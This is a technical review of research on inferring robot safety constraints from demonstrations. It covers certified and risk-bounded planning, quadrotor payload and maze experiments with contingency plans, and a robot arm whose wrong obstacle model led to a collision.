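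A parametric family can classify many of the states that a grid leaves undetermined. If every cell in the outer layer of a box is forbidden, the inside must be forbidden too. More usefully for a certified planner, evidence of danger can also enlarge the region certified as safe. Suppose the forbidden set is a single interval on a line. Demonstrations have visited the points 2 and 8, and a lower-cost trajectory shows that some point between them is forbidden. An interval that contained this forbidden point and also reached below 2 would have to contain 2, which is safe. The same argument applies at 8, so everything below 2 or above 8 is certified safe, although no demonstration went there. Without the evidence of danger, the interval could lie anywhere that avoids 2 and 8, and only those two points would be certified. The journal version gives this example, without the numbers, to explain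 why a parametric learner can extrapolate and a grid cannot.

### Time steps and the direction of errors

Robots move continuously, but the learner represents a path as a finite list of states. If a lower-cost path clips the corner of an obstacle between two listed states, the learner wrongly concludes that one of the listed states is forbidden, although all of them are allowed. For grids, Chou and colleagues bound how far such a mistake can lie from the real obstacle. The bound is the greatest distance between two points on any sampled stretch of path, plus the radius of the smallest ball that holds a grid cell. In their test with a simple car model, the bound was 8.2 units on a map about 8 units wide, so it excluded almost nothing. The actual mistakes were much smaller, a few cells near the obstacle. The 2018 paper reports that further demonstrations remove such mistakes. When a demonstration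 passes through a cell wrongly marked as forbidden, the learner discards the trajectory that caused the cell to be marked.

Mistakes of this kind mostly make a planner avoid ground that it could have used. Chou and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the certified-safe region stays within the allowed region even with continuous motion. Their proof reuses the discrete-time argument, which needs the true θ to be among the consistent ones. A wrongly blamed state can rule out the true θ, so the claim seems justified only when the listed moments are close enough together that no lower-cost path passes through the obstacle between them. In two of the 2018 experiments, straight lines between the waypoints of some demonstrations also pass through the obstacle, because only the waypoints had to avoid it.

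Several other approximations in the method can only err on the cautious side. Allowing for an uncertain cost enlarges F_θ, and so does the simplified version of the KKT conditions that the glassware task needs. A larger F_θ means more constraints to satisfy, so the certified-safe region shrinks or stays the same. Covering that region with boxes can lose some certified states but never adds any. Two other shortcuts lack this guarantee, for the reasons given earlier. One is relaxing the KKT conditions to fit imperfect human demonstrations, as in the bartender task. The other is adding boxes to the assumed family only until the data fit, as with the quadrotor's buildings, because the learner may stop at too few and certify unsafe states as safe.

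### If the certified region is too small

A planner that finds no certified trajectory can fall back on avoiding only the certified-unsafe region. Chou and colleagues propose this but do not test it.

The protection this gives depends on how much the demonstrations have certified as unsafe, which can be very little. In the earlier example where a wall of zero thickness could explain every bend, the certified-unsafe region had no area, so the fallback would have accepted any path, including one straight through the obstacle. In the U-shaped example, a path could enter the obstacle through the undecided cells along its straight sides.

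The fallback also treats all ambiguous states alike. In the room with the lower route walled off, only the part of the column between y = 2 and y = 3 is certified unsafe. A planner that minimises length would pick the straight route. The ceiling route is only slightly longer and, under the uniform prior, half as likely to hit the box, but the planner needs a constraint belief to favour it.

### Planning with one constraint instead of all of them

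Many later systems estimate a single constraint and plan with it instead of keeping the set of consistent constraints. *DEMONSTRATE*, the 2025 system mentioned earlier, turns written commands into motions of a robot arm. A language model splits a command into sub-tasks, and a learned map converts the description of each sub-task into weights for a cost function. All the sub-tasks share a single vector of constraint parameters, ρ. The system learns the cost from demonstrations in which the forbidden region does not affect the best path, and it learns ρ from a second batch in which the demonstrator has to steer around that region. A model predictive controller, which replans a short stretch ahead at every time step, then treats ρ as the true constraint.

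Speed is a good reason to use a single ρ. Checking a state then only requires evaluating a formula, whereas a controller that replans at every time step cannot wait 12 seconds for an integer program. Stored boxes would also be quick to check, but the controller would have to choose a box at every step, which is a harder optimisation problem than staying on the right side of one smooth boundary.

The system loses the guarantee that came from agreement among all the consistent constraints. A certified plan is safe as long as the true constraint is in F_θ, but a plan made with one estimate is safe only if that estimate forbids everything the true constraint forbids along the path. Fitting the demonstrations does not ensure this. In the worked example, a top edge at t = 4 fits the data exactly as well as one at t = 7, and a planner that used t = 4 would take the straight route and hit the box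 half the time.

*DEMONSTRATE* is meant to err in the safe direction by overestimating the forbidden region. That helps near places where demonstrators had to steer around something, but the recordings put no limit on how far the forbidden region extends elsewhere. Errors in the estimated cost also affect the estimate of the forbidden region, because the learner uses that cost to decide which alternative motions should count as violations. Before acting on a new sub-task, the system compares a numerical representation of its description with those of the demonstrated sub-tasks. This check can catch a command unlike anything demonstrated, but not a wrong ρ.

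The 2019 paper gives some evidence on how much the choice matters. Chou and colleagues trained a neural network to classify states, using the same safe and unsafe trajectories. It was less accurate than their own method on the arm and the quadrotor, and on the arm, adding demonstrations sometimes lowered its accuracy and sometimes raised it. They attributed this to the network being a single constraint that fits the data only approximately. The comparison somewhat favored their method, though, because the network had no built-in information that the constraint was a box, and they scored it only on states that their method had been able to certify. On a diagonal obstacle, which upright boxes fit badly, the network did about as well as their method.

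## A quadrotor with an uncertain payload, where no plan satisfies every possible constraint

In both arm tasks the demonstrations determined the whole constraint, so planning only through certified states ruled out no safe plans. The uncertainty-aware paper, which Chou and colleagues presented at the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2020, includes a simulated quadrotor task for which no certified plan exists.

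The quadrotor has to carry a payload past an obstacle, but the learner knows neither the payload's weight nor the obstacle's full extent. Six of the constraint's seven parameters describe the faces of a box-shaped obstacle, and the seventh is an upper limit on ‖u‖², the squared size of the control input. This limit represents the payload's weight, because a heavier payload leaves less thrust to spare.

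A single demonstration doesn't determine how far the obstacle extends along the y-axis. It does show that inputs with ‖u‖² up to 97.85 are safe. The KKT conditions imply that the demonstrator never reached the input limit, so the limit is above 97.85. Chou and colleagues put it between 97.85 and 100. They must have assumed the upper bound beforehand, because a demonstration that never reaches the limit can't rule out an arbitrarily high one.

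This range matters more than it seems to, because hovering uses nearly all the allowed thrust. The modeled quadrotor has a mass of 1 kg, so hovering takes 9.81 newtons, or 96.2 when squared. A limit of 97.85 on squared thrust leaves about 0.08 newtons for climbing, and a limit of 100 leaves 0.19, more than twice as much.

The new task starts from a low position and limits each planned trajectory to 30 time steps. No trajectory that short can reach the goal and satisfy all the consistent constraints. The certified-safe region might still connect the start to the goal, but the quadrotor can't get through it fast enough.

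### Finding every consistent constraint

A planner can certify a state by checking whether any consistent constraint forbids it, but to calculate a probability it needs the whole set F_θ, including its volume. Chou and colleagues prove that if the forbidden region is a union of boxes, F_θ is also a union of finitely many boxes, in parameter space. The solver has a finite number of yes-or-no choices to make, such as whether a demonstrated state touches a particular face of the obstacle. Once those choices are made, the KKT conditions apply to each parameter separately. They fix its value, bound it on one side, or leave it free. Each set of choices therefore gives an interval for every parameter, and the intervals together form a box.

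Their algorithm looks for the largest box on which the KKT conditions hold everywhere. A box contains infinitely many values of θ, but a solver can check a linear condition for all of them at once. If the box has centre θ and half-widths sᵢ, the condition a·θ ≤ b holds throughout the box exactly when

a·θ + Σ |aᵢ| sᵢ ≤ b.

The solver maximises the geometric mean of the half-widths, which selects the same box as maximising the volume and is easier to compute. It then excludes that box and repeats the search until no consistent θ remains.

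If the search stops, the boxes cover all of F_θ, because the solver would have found another box if any θ were left over. For unions of boxes, Chou and colleagues prove that the search always stops. Extending the faces of F_θ in every direction produces a grid with finitely many cells. The largest available box never ends partway through a cell, since it could then grow to the cell's edge, so every round removes at least one whole cell. The search took 3.3 seconds for the payload task. For slanted or curved constraints, the algorithm uses zonotopes (shapes built by adding line segments) instead of boxes. The proof doesn't cover zonotopes, and a two-dimensional example with four unknown coefficients took 30 minutes.

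Chou and colleagues assume that a demonstration is equally likely under every θ that makes it locally optimal, and impossible under any other. By Bayes' rule, the constraint belief is then the prior p(θ), cut down to F_θ and rescaled:

b(θ) = p(θ) / ∫ p(θ′) dθ′ for θ in F_θ, with the integral over F_θ, and b(θ) = 0 elsewhere.

With a uniform prior, the probability of any set of constraints is its share of the volume of F_θ.

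The assumption of equal likelihood discards some evidence. Suppose one constraint allows two locally optimal routes and another allows only one of them. If a demonstrator takes the route both allow, that is some evidence for the second constraint, because under the first they might have taken the other route. Scobee and Sastry (2019) use this kind of evidence in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculating how likely the demonstrations are under different constraints and adding the constraints that raise the likelihood most. This gives a best estimate, but a risk-bounded planner needs the whole distribution over constraints.

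### Planning within a risk limit

The planner's ideal problem is to

minimise c(ξ), subject to: ξ obeys the dynamics and all known constraints; Pr(ξ is safe) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here c(ξ) is the cost of trajectory ξ, and Pr(ξ is safe) is the total belief in the constraints that the whole trajectory satisfies. In *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision*, de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2023) point out that most planners for robots among moving obstacles instead limit the risk at each time step, and that the summed risk then grows with the number of steps, whatever the real risk is. One unknown thrust limit determines whether each of the quadrotor's steps is safe, so the steps are linked, like the points on the ceiling route in the worked example.

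The ideal problem is intractable in general, because the set of constraints that a trajectory satisfies can have a complicated shape and changes with every change to the trajectory. The tractable version has the solver choose a few boxes of constraints, B₁ to B_N, together with the trajectory. It adds three conditions:

- the trajectory is safe for every θ in every chosen box
- the boxes lie inside F_θ and do not overlap
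- Vol(B₁) + … + Vol(B_N) ≥ (1 − ε) Vol(F_θ)

With a uniform prior, the sum of the box volumes divided by Vol(F_θ) is the probability that the true constraint lies in one of the boxes. The trajectory satisfies every constraint in the boxes and perhaps others, so its probability of being safe is at least this high. Chou and colleagues therefore prove that any solution respects the risk limit of the ideal problem, though its cost may be higher than necessary.

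The extra cost arises when a few boxes can't fill the set of constraints that a path satisfies. Suppose the right-hand and top edges of an obstacle are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a path has a single waypoint in the ambiguous region, at (0.5, 0.5). The obstacle covers that point only if both edges lie beyond 0.5, so the path is safe with probability 3/4. The safe combinations form an L shape, and the largest single box inside it has probability 1/2. At ε = 0.3, a planner with one box would reject this path even though its real risk is 0.25, while a planner with two boxes would accept it.

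The proof covers only the planned trajectory. Chou and colleagues planned with a double integrator, which treats the quadrotor as a point with directly controlled acceleration, so the real motion can differ from the plan. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) addresses the gap between a planning model and the true dynamics, but its failure level is an average over randomly drawn planning problems, so a level of 5% allows some kinds of problem to fail much more often than others. The ε of Chou and colleagues instead applies to a single plan and measures uncertainty about one fixed constraint.

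Even the tractable version can be slow, so the paper gives two shortcuts. The first replaces each volume in the sum with the geometric mean of the box's sides, which makes the condition linear but can let the plan exceed the risk limit. If F_θ is a cube with sides of length 1, a cube inside it with sides of length 0.5 contains 12.5% of the belief but would count as 50%. A designer can compensate by tightening the limit until the plan passes the original test.

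The second shortcut, which Chou and colleagues used for the payload task, adds boxes one at a time and keeps the earlier ones fixed. It doesn't make the plan worse if there are enough boxes and satisfying one possible constraint never prevents the plan from satisfying another. The payload task probably fails the second condition because no plan can satisfy all its possible constraints, so the planner may have missed a safer plan. Chou and colleagues report that the shortcut works well in practice.

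Because no certified plan exists, the designer has to decide how much risk to allow. For the payload, Chou and colleagues asked for the smallest ε at which the solver could find a plan. The solver took 1.1 seconds and returned a plan that satisfies 69.10% of the consistent constraints, so ε is about 0.31, and a limit of 0.05 would have produced no plan. For the quadrotor in a maze, they instead minimised the ratio of cost to safety probability, and for constraints that boxes don't represent well, they used roadmap planners with sampled constraints.

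This first plan climbs over every possible obstacle, so its only risk is exceeding the control limit. If the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 97.85 and 100, a 69.10% chance of safety corresponds to a peak ‖u‖² of about 98.51.

### What the quadrotor does after a violation

The quadrotor has a bump sensor to detect collisions and a torque sensor to detect control violations. When either sensor detects a violation, the policy removes every possible constraint that would have allowed the attempted state or input, then replans with the remaining ones. For example, if the first plan violates the thrust limit, only limits below about 98.51 remain, and the next plan must account for the possible obstacles while using less thrust.

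The policy can prepare these contingency plans before departure. A violation can occur only at an ambiguous state or input, so the plan needs contingencies only at those points, and each contingency plan needs further contingencies at its own ambiguous points. Some of these can be omitted because earlier safe steps rule out the violation. In a smaller example in the paper, a path over a box of unknown height has two ambiguous waypoints, and every consistent box that covers the second also covers the first. The policy therefore needs no plan for a collision at the second waypoint after passing safely through the first.

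Preparing the plans in advance requires a finite list of possible sensor readings, a maximum depth for the tree of plans, and the assumption that no unknown obstacles appear. If something unexpected appears, the policy must compute a new plan during the flight, which can be slow.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish reactive methods, which switch to a fallback after the vehicle detects a problem, from proactive ones, which keep a safe response available for each possibility until the vehicle learns which is true. For example, a proactive car approaching a junction drives so that it can still stop if another car turns. The payload policy has its fallbacks ready, but it is closer to reactive. It chooses the first plan based on that plan's chance of success, without considering how good the contingencies will be.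 Because the sensors detect only violations that have already happened, a contingency can prevent a second violation but not the first.

Always choosing the plan most likely to succeed doesn't necessarily minimise the expected number of violations. Suppose ten constraints are equally likely. Plan A satisfies constraints 1 to 5, plan B satisfies 6 to 10, and plan C satisfies 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8. The policy would try C first, which fails with probability 0.4, and then A or B. Both attempts fail with probability 0.2, so the expected number of violations is 0.6. Trying A first, and then B if A fails, reduces it to 0.5. Chou and colleagues motivate their choice with a result that greedy rules of this kind come within a fixed factor of the optimum in some search problems.

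### Violations per run

Chou and colleagues tested the policy on constraints drawn uniformly from F_θ and compared it with two other planners. One adds constraints drawn from the belief one by one until the problem becomes infeasible, then uses the last feasible plan. The other is an optimistic planner that keeps a buffer of 0.5 around the certified-unsafe region in the uncertain directions. The paper also illustrates two runs, with true control limits of 98.27 and 98.55.

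| Planner | Violations per run (mean ± standard deviation) | Run with limit 98.27 | Run with limit 98.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-bounded, with contingencies | 0.54 ± 0.94 | 1 | 0 |
| Sampled constraints | 1.30 ± 1.36 | 6 | 4 |
| Optimistic | 9.10 ± 4.65 | 25 | 15 |

The two illustrated runs fit the estimate that the first plan peaks at about 98.51, because that plan failed under the lower limit and succeeded under the higher one. The runs are not typical for the other planners, since in the first run both the sampling planner and the optimistic planner had violation counts more than three standard deviations above their averages.

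A certified planner would have made no deliveries and so had no violations. The risk-bounded policy makes the delivery possible, with about a 31% chance of at least one violation. Some violations are worse than others, but the count treats a moment of excess thrust the same as a collision. Although the first plan happens to risk only excess thrust, the policy would have chosen a plan with a 30% chance of hitting the obstacle over one with a 31% chance of exceeding the thrust limit.

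The optimistic planner does badly because a single demonstration leaves a lot of ambiguous ground, and it discovers the obstacle there by collision.

The sampling planner is a variant of the scenario approach, a standard way to handle uncertain constraints. Grammatico, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *A scenario approach for non-convex control design*, describe the basic idea: draw N constraints at random, find the best solution that satisfies all of them, and choose N large enough that the solution will probably satisfy most constraints that were not drawn. For convex problems, N can be moderate. They quote the sufficient size

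N ≥ (e/(e − 1)) · (1/ε) · (ζ − 1 + ln(1/β)),

where e is the base of natural logarithms, β is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and ζ measures how many of the drawn constraints can determine the solution. With ε = 0.05, β = 0.001 and ζ = 10, about 500 samples are enough. For non-convex problems, which include most obstacle avoidance, ζ can be unbounded. An older and more general bound that they also quote, based on a different measure of complexity, requires about 5,000 samples if that measure is also 10.

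Such guarantees assume that the sampled problem is feasible with probability one, however many samples are drawn, as Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026) state in *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints*. The payload task violates this assumption because its sampled problem becomes infeasible after enough samples, so the planner in the comparison has no guarantee.

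The sampling planner also can't choose which constraints to give up. Each constraint it draws has a 31% chance of ruling out the risk-bounded policy's first plan, so with three draws there is a 67% chance that at least one will. The sampling planner must then satisfy that constraint, even if the resulting plan violates many more of the constraints it didn't draw. The risk-bounded planner can leave out a constraint if doing so lets it satisfy more of the others. Later scenario planners can do something similar. De Groot and colleagues, for example, draw extra samples and discard some of the most restrictive ones before optimising, partly to avoid infeasibility. The average of 1.30 violations may therefore make sampling in general look weaker than it is.

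### Checking the average by hand

We can compare the average of 0.54 with a prediction from the planner's own probabilities. For the first plan and each contingency, Chou and colleagues report the share of the remaining constraints that the plan satisfies. The last column below is calculated from these shares, since the run ends with a given plan if every earlier plan fails and this one succeeds.

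| Plan | Share of remaining constraints satisfied | Chance that the run ends with this plan |
|---|---|---|
| First plan | 69.10% | 69.1% |
| Contingency 1 | 54.90% | 17.0% |
| Contingency 2 | 56.33% | 7.9% |
| Contingency 3 | 73.91% | 4.5% |
| Contingency 4 | 98.00% | 1.6% |

The expected number of violations is the chance of at least one, plus the chance of at least two, and so on. The first plan fails with probability 0.309. The first contingency then fails with probability 0.451, so the chance of at least two violations is 0.309 × 0.451, or 0.139. Continuing in this way gives

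0.309 + 0.139 + 0.061 + 0.016 + 0.0003 ≈ 0.525.

The same probabilities give a standard deviation of 0.93, against the reported 0.94. Chou and colleagues found that the predicted frequencies closely matched those observed over 500,000 trials. If the reported average comes from those trials, its standard error is only about 0.001, so the difference between 0.525 and 0.54 is too large to be chance. The boxes can't be the cause, because leaving out satisfied constraints would make the prediction too high. The difference must come from an approximation elsewhere in the calculation, but it is far too small to affect the comparison with the other planners.

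The match shows that the planner adds up its probabilities correctly, but not that the probabilities are right, because the test drew its true constraints from the same uniform distribution over F_θ that the planner assumed. If the real payloads were mostly heavy, the planner would still have calculated 69.10%, and the test result would still have matched it.

Statisticians use such tests to find errors in software. In *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018), Talts, Betancourt and colleagues draw parameters from the prior, simulate data from them, and check whether the software's results are consistent with those parameters. They stress that this checks only the computation and can't establish that the model is rich enough to capture the truth. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the payload test because it draws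 the parameters from the belief updated on the actual data, which concentrates the check on the cases that matter for those data. But it also simulates new data for each draw and repeats the inference, whereas the payload test kept the one demonstration and never repeated the learning step.

Testing the belief itself would require weights and obstacles chosen without reference to F_θ, with a new demonstration for each. Until then, the risk figure depends on the assumption that the range ends at 100, much as the ceiling route's risk depended on the assumed range of heights. A plan that peaks at 98.51 would have about a 42% chance of staying within the limit if the range ended at 99, and about 84% if it ended at 102.

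## A quadrotor in a maze: the price of guaranteed safety when a safe route exists

The payload task had no certified plan, so it couldn't show what a planner gives up by guaranteeing safety. Another experiment by Chou and colleagues can, because its maze has a certified route from start to goal. Chou (2022), in *Safe End-to-end Learning-based Robot Autonomy via Integrated Perception, Planning, and Control*, calls guaranteed-safe planning "impossible in most realistic scenarios", since there are usually too many possible constraints to satisfy at once. By that standard, the maze is a favourable case for a certified planner.

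A simulated quadrotor has to fly from the bottom of the maze to the top. Some of the obstacles are known exactly. Five demonstrations reveal five more but give little information about their sizes. Each of these five is a box with six faces, so together they have 30 parameters. The quadrotor also carries a laser scanner that detects obstacles up to two metres away, whereas the payload quadrotor could find an obstacle only by hitting it.

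Detours and forced stops both add a lot to the cost of a flight, which is the sum of ‖u‖², the squared size of the control input, over all time steps. If a point mass starts and ends at rest and covers a distance d in a time T, the minimum cost in continuous time is 12d²/T³, so going twice as far in the same time quadruples the cost. Stopping halfway also quadruples it if the total time stays the same, because each half then has a cost of 12(d/2)²/(T/2)³, or 24d²/T³.

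### Cost divided by the probability of safety

For the payload, Chou and colleagues looked for the safest plan. In the maze they wanted a low expected cost, and at each planning step they minimised the ratio

c(ξ) / Pr(ξ is safe).

The designer doesn't have to choose a risk limit ε. Instead, a plan with a 50% chance of being safe must have less than half the cost of a guaranteed-safe plan to be preferred over it.

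The ratio is only a rule of thumb for choosing the next plan. It would equal the expected total cost if every failed attempt cost as much as a complete flight and every attempt had the same chance of success, because the quadrotor would then need 1/Pr attempts on average. Neither condition holds in the maze, where the quadrotor usually notices a blocked passage partway through the flight and the passage stays blocked.

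Chou and colleagues support the quadrotor's policy with the same result on greedy rules that they use for the payload policy. The result comes from *Optimal and myopic search in a binary random vector* (Dor, Greenshtein and Korach, 1998) and concerns checking the entries in a list of 0s and 1s one at a time to find out whether they are all 0, when their joint probabilities are known. It doesn't carry over directly to the maze, because it counts only checks, and a quadrotor that has flown into one passage must fly out before it can try another.

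The ratio is awkward to minimise directly, so the solver answers a series of yes-or-no questions instead. For a given number α, is there a trajectory with

c(ξ) − α Pr(ξ is safe) ≤ 0?

If there is, a ratio of α or lower is achievable and the solver tries a smaller α. Otherwise it tries a larger one. In the room with the unknown top edge, the certified route passes the test with α = 13, since 12 − 13 is negative. No route passes with α = 11, because the certified route gives 12 − 11 = 1 and the ceiling route gives 10.25 − 8.25 = 2. The best ratio is therefore between 11 and 13, and halving that interval eight times locates it to within 0.01.

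Each question becomes a mixed-integer problem with convex conditions only after the planner replaces the volume of its boxes of constraints with something linear. The geometric mean of a box's sides, the replacement described for the payload task, works less well as the number of uncertain parameters grows. If all 30 parameters were uncertain, a box containing half of the belief would score 0.5^(1/30), or about 0.98, so a plan with a 50% chance of safety would score almost as high as one certain to be safe. The demonstrations reduce this error by fixing some of the faces, and the planner can calculate the true volume for any plan it finds.

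### The detour, the dead end and the gap

Chou and colleagues drew the true obstacles uniformly from F_θ and compared three planners.

| Planner | Cost (mean ± standard deviation) | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 6.29 | Took a long detour that is safe under every consistent constraint |
| Optimistic | 5.51 ± 1.65 | Explored a gap that was probably a dead end |
| Belief-based | 1.28 ± 0.27 | Flew through a gap that was probably open, with detours prepared |

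The certified planner's cost has no spread because it flies the same trajectory whatever the true obstacles are.

The optimistic planner follows a method from *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments* (Janson, Hu and Pavone, 2018) for robots with no map. It treats unseen space as free, picks a temporary goal on the edge of what it has seen, flies there and looks again. In the maze, Chou and colleagues added a 0.1-metre buffer around known obstacles in the uncertain directions. The direct way to the goal runs between two known obstacles. One demonstration implies another obstacle that probably fills this gap, but the optimistic planner ignores that probability and explores the gap. Its average cost is only 12% below that of the certified detour.

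The belief-based policy avoids this gap and the left side of the maze, where an uncertain obstacle might create another dead end. It goes right and climbs high enough to clear every possible version of one uncertain obstacle, so it can keep its speed instead of approaching cautiously to look for a shortcut. It then risks a path through ambiguous space between another uncertain obstacle and a known one below it. This passage is completely blocked only if the uncertain obstacle reaches all the way down to the known one, which is unlikely under the belief. Chou and colleagues prepared four contingency plans for the passage, three for a partial blockage and one for a complete one.

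The certified route has 4.9 times the cost of the average belief-based flight. If the flights took equal time and cost grew with the square of distance, the certified route would be only about 2.2 times as long.

The belief-based costs also varied little, so expensive failures were rare. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a given mean and standard deviation, implies that at most about 0.3% of the belief-based flights cost as much as the certified one.

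### Braking before unseen ground

Chou and colleagues added conditions that keep the quadrotor out of inevitable collision states, so the lower cost did not come from accepting collisions. The concept comes from Fraichard and Asama's *Inevitable collision states* (2004). A robot is in such a state if it will eventually hit something whatever it does next, like a car driving at full speed towards a tree two metres away. A robot with limited sensing must also allow for obstacles it hasn't detected yet, so it always needs a way to stop within space it knows is free.

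For a point that can brake at a rate a in any direction, the stopping distance from speed v is v²/(2a). If the nearest ground ahead that might be blocked is a distance D away, the robot can stop in time only if

v²/(2a) ≤ D, or equivalently v ≤ √(2aD).

With braking of 1 m/s² and a clear view of two metres, the speed limit is 2 m/s. The laser needs a line of sight, so it can't detect ground behind an obstacle, even well within two metres. At a corner that hides everything more than half a metre ahead, the limit falls to 1 m/s. In one of Janson and colleagues' simulations, a vehicle took corners wide although nobody had programmed it to. A wide turn is longer, but it reveals the next corridor earlier, so the vehicle has to slow down less.

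The double-integrator robot brakes at 1 m/s², so it needs 18 metres to stop from its top speed of 6 m/s. If it could see only two metres ahead, it could not safely exceed 2 m/s, a third of its top speed. Real robots also need a margin for their size. *SEAMLiS* (2026), which describes a safety system for teams of exploring robots, requires the sensing range to be at least the braking distance plus a safety radius. A radius of half a metre would reduce the limit from 2 m/s to about 1.7 m/s.

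Braking distance alone isn't enough for a vehicle that has to steer, so Janson and colleagues check whether it could stop in time by braking straight ahead, while turning left or while turning right. If none of these emergency manoeuvres works, the planner rejects the state. This check can exclude a state from which another manoeuvre would have worked, but it doesn't allow a dangerous one. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2019) treats all unknown space as an obstacle and uses the vehicle's dynamics to calculate the states from which even the best control might not prevent a collision. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that a robot could do this calculation once, before setting off, if its surroundings were fully known and never changed. Otherwise it has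 to update the result as it goes.

In the maze, every scan also updates the constraint belief. A scan identifies points as free or blocked, and the policy discards every θ that is inconsistent with any of them, using the same search for boxes as before the flight. Because the obstacles are assumed to be boxes, one free point above the box in the worked example would show that everything between it and the ceiling is free, including any part beyond the laser's range.

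So the quadrotor *plans* through ambiguous space, but by the time it can no longer stop before reaching a point, every remaining constraint allows that point. If the passage turns out to be blocked, it brakes and takes a detour. Janson and colleagues write that "the worst we can lose is time". The guarantee requires a robot that can stop and wait. The small aircraft in the worked example always flies forward, so it would need room to circle inside the space it had already seen.

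If the assumptions hold, the belief-based policy is as free of collisions as the certified planner. The certified planner's route has a higher cost, but it never has to change and its cost is known before take-off. Part of the difference between 6.29 and 1.28 arises because the certified planner doesn't use the laser. If it had replanned whenever a scan enlarged the certified-safe region, it might have found some shortcuts, provided its detour passed close enough for the laser to detect them.

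### How far the result carries

As in the payload test, the true constraints came from the planner's belief, which may not be realistic. But a bad belief is less serious here because it leads to detours instead of collisions. Suppose the quadrotor flew to the gap, found it closed, returned to the start and then took the certified route. If the wasted trip had twice the cost of an average belief-based flight (an invented figure), the total would be 2.56 + 6.29, or 8.85. Trying the gap would still have a lower average cost if the chance of finding it open were above about 34%. The threshold for the ceiling route in the worked example was 64%.

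Protection against collisions is weaker on ground that only the demonstrations certify. The belief-based policy gains speed by flying where no constraint consistent with the demonstrations puts an obstacle, apparently without having to see that ground first. If there were an obstacle there that no demonstration had revealed, the laser would detect it from two metres away, which might be too late to stop. Janson and colleagues' original method is slower but safer in this respect, because it treats ground as free only if the robot has seen that it is.

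The braking conditions also assume the double-integrator model from the payload task, but a real quadrotor has to tilt before it can brake. If tilting took 0.3 seconds at 2 m/s, the quadrotor would travel 0.6 metres before it began to slow down, almost a third of its two-metre view. Chou and colleagues start an optimiser from the simplified plan to produce a trajectory that obeys the full quadrotor dynamics, but this doesn't extend the braking guarantee to those dynamics. They report no collision counts for the maze, so the evidence for safety is the planner's design.

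The optimistic planner could have been a stronger baseline. Janson and colleagues' method accepts any guess about the unseen space, and it stays safe even if the guess is wrong. If Chou and colleagues had supplied the likely sizes of the obstacles, it would probably have avoided the dead end. The cost of 5.51 therefore mostly measures the effect of ignoring the demonstrations.

Optimistic planning has done better on other maps. Janson and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that learns to predict collisions, using 500 random hallway maps without dead ends. The earlier method would have matched their method's travel time only with about a 5% chance of a collision. On a separate map with dead ends, a wide turn let the vehicle detect one early and lose little time.

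One maze can't show how much requiring certainty restricts or lengthens plans in general, because the effect varies by task. Certification ruled out no safe plans in the arm tasks and every plan in the payload task. In the worked example, the certified path was 14% longer than the average path of a robot that learned t before leaving.

The choice of cost also matters, because hovering appears to add nothing to it in the maze. Under the payload task's model, a single time step of hovering would add about 96, but the average costs here are all below 7. Planning took about a minute, so a quadrotor that had to stop and compute a new plan in mid-air would lose about a minute that the reported cost wouldn't include.

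## A robot arm near a shelf, where the assumed shape of the constraint was wrong

In both quadrotor tests, Chou and colleagues drew the true obstacles from F_θ, so the assumed family was always right. In the third experiment of the uncertainty-aware paper, the assumed family is wrong. A 7-joint arm has to move from below a shelf in a storage rack to above it. The learner has two demonstrations and models the shelf as a single box with six unknown faces. The model doesn't include another object that stands on the lower shelf.

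The demonstrations certify part of the shelf as unsafe and leave an ambiguous region around it. The first plan swings the arm around and over that region, and the arm hits the object on the way.

### How occupied space came to be certified as safe

In the earlier example of a forbidden interval on a line, demonstrations had visited the points 2 and 8, and evidence of danger between them let the learner certify everything below 2 as safe. If a second forbidden interval ran from 0 to 1, the one-interval model would still fit the same recordings, so the learner would certify that second interval as safe.

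After the collision at the rack, Chou and colleagues found that no single box was consistent with the demonstrations, the space the arm had already moved through, and the contact. Every box consistent with the demonstrations and the earlier motion must therefore have excluded all the points where the contact could have been. The one-box model had certified all those points as safe, so a certified planner that relied on it could also have hit the object.

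A richer family would have prevented the false certificate, but richer families can also certify fewer states. If the learner in the interval example allows for two intervals, the recordings certify only the points 2 and 8 themselves. For some obstacles, no finite number of the assumed shapes gives an exact match. A diagonal bar, for example, would take infinitely many upright boxes. When Chou and colleagues used upright boxes to learn such a bar, they needed three boxes to fit one demonstration, five to fit two, and six to fit three or four.

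The learner can detect that the assumed shape is wrong only when no θ fits the data. At that point every state passes the planner's safety query, even the middle of the shelf, because there is no consistent θ left to forbid it. The planner therefore has to check first that at least one θ fits. Even if one does, the assumed shape may still be wrong. If the object had stood directly against the shelf, one larger box might have explained the contact, and the learner would have kept the one-box model.

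### Learning from a contact of unknown position

The arm has no touch-sensitive skin, so it detects contact through the torques at its joints. If a joint registers an unexpected torque, the contact must be somewhere beyond that joint, because a push on the forearm, for example, cannot twist the wrist. At the rack, this showed that the contact was on the end effector (the arm's hand), but not where on it.

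Chou and colleagues represented the contact by 300 sampled points on the end effector, p₁ to p₃₀₀, and required that

g(p₁, θ) > 0 or g(p₂, θ) > 0 or … or g(p₃₀₀, θ) > 0.

At least one of the 300 points must be forbidden, but the solver may choose which. All samples from the space the arm crossed without contact must be allowed. No single box met these conditions, so the learner added a second, which raised the number of unknown parameters from 6 to 12. The contact now has 600 possible explanations, because each point could lie in either box. The new belief is uniform over all pairs of boxes that fit.

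This belief includes an ambiguous region around the object on the lower shelf. The next plan keeps the arm farther from the rack, and the arm reaches the goal. Two is still only the smallest number of boxes that fits, so the learner could miss a third object in the same way.

### Planning with a sample of the possible constraints

The risk-bounded planner for the quadrotors optimised over boxes of constraints. That doesn't work well for an arm, because the space it occupies is a complicated function of its joint angles. Chou and colleagues instead sample a finite number of constraints from the belief, 100 in this experiment, and plan on a roadmap, which is a graph of robot positions joined by short motions. They describe one planner that minimises violations and another that minimises expected cost.

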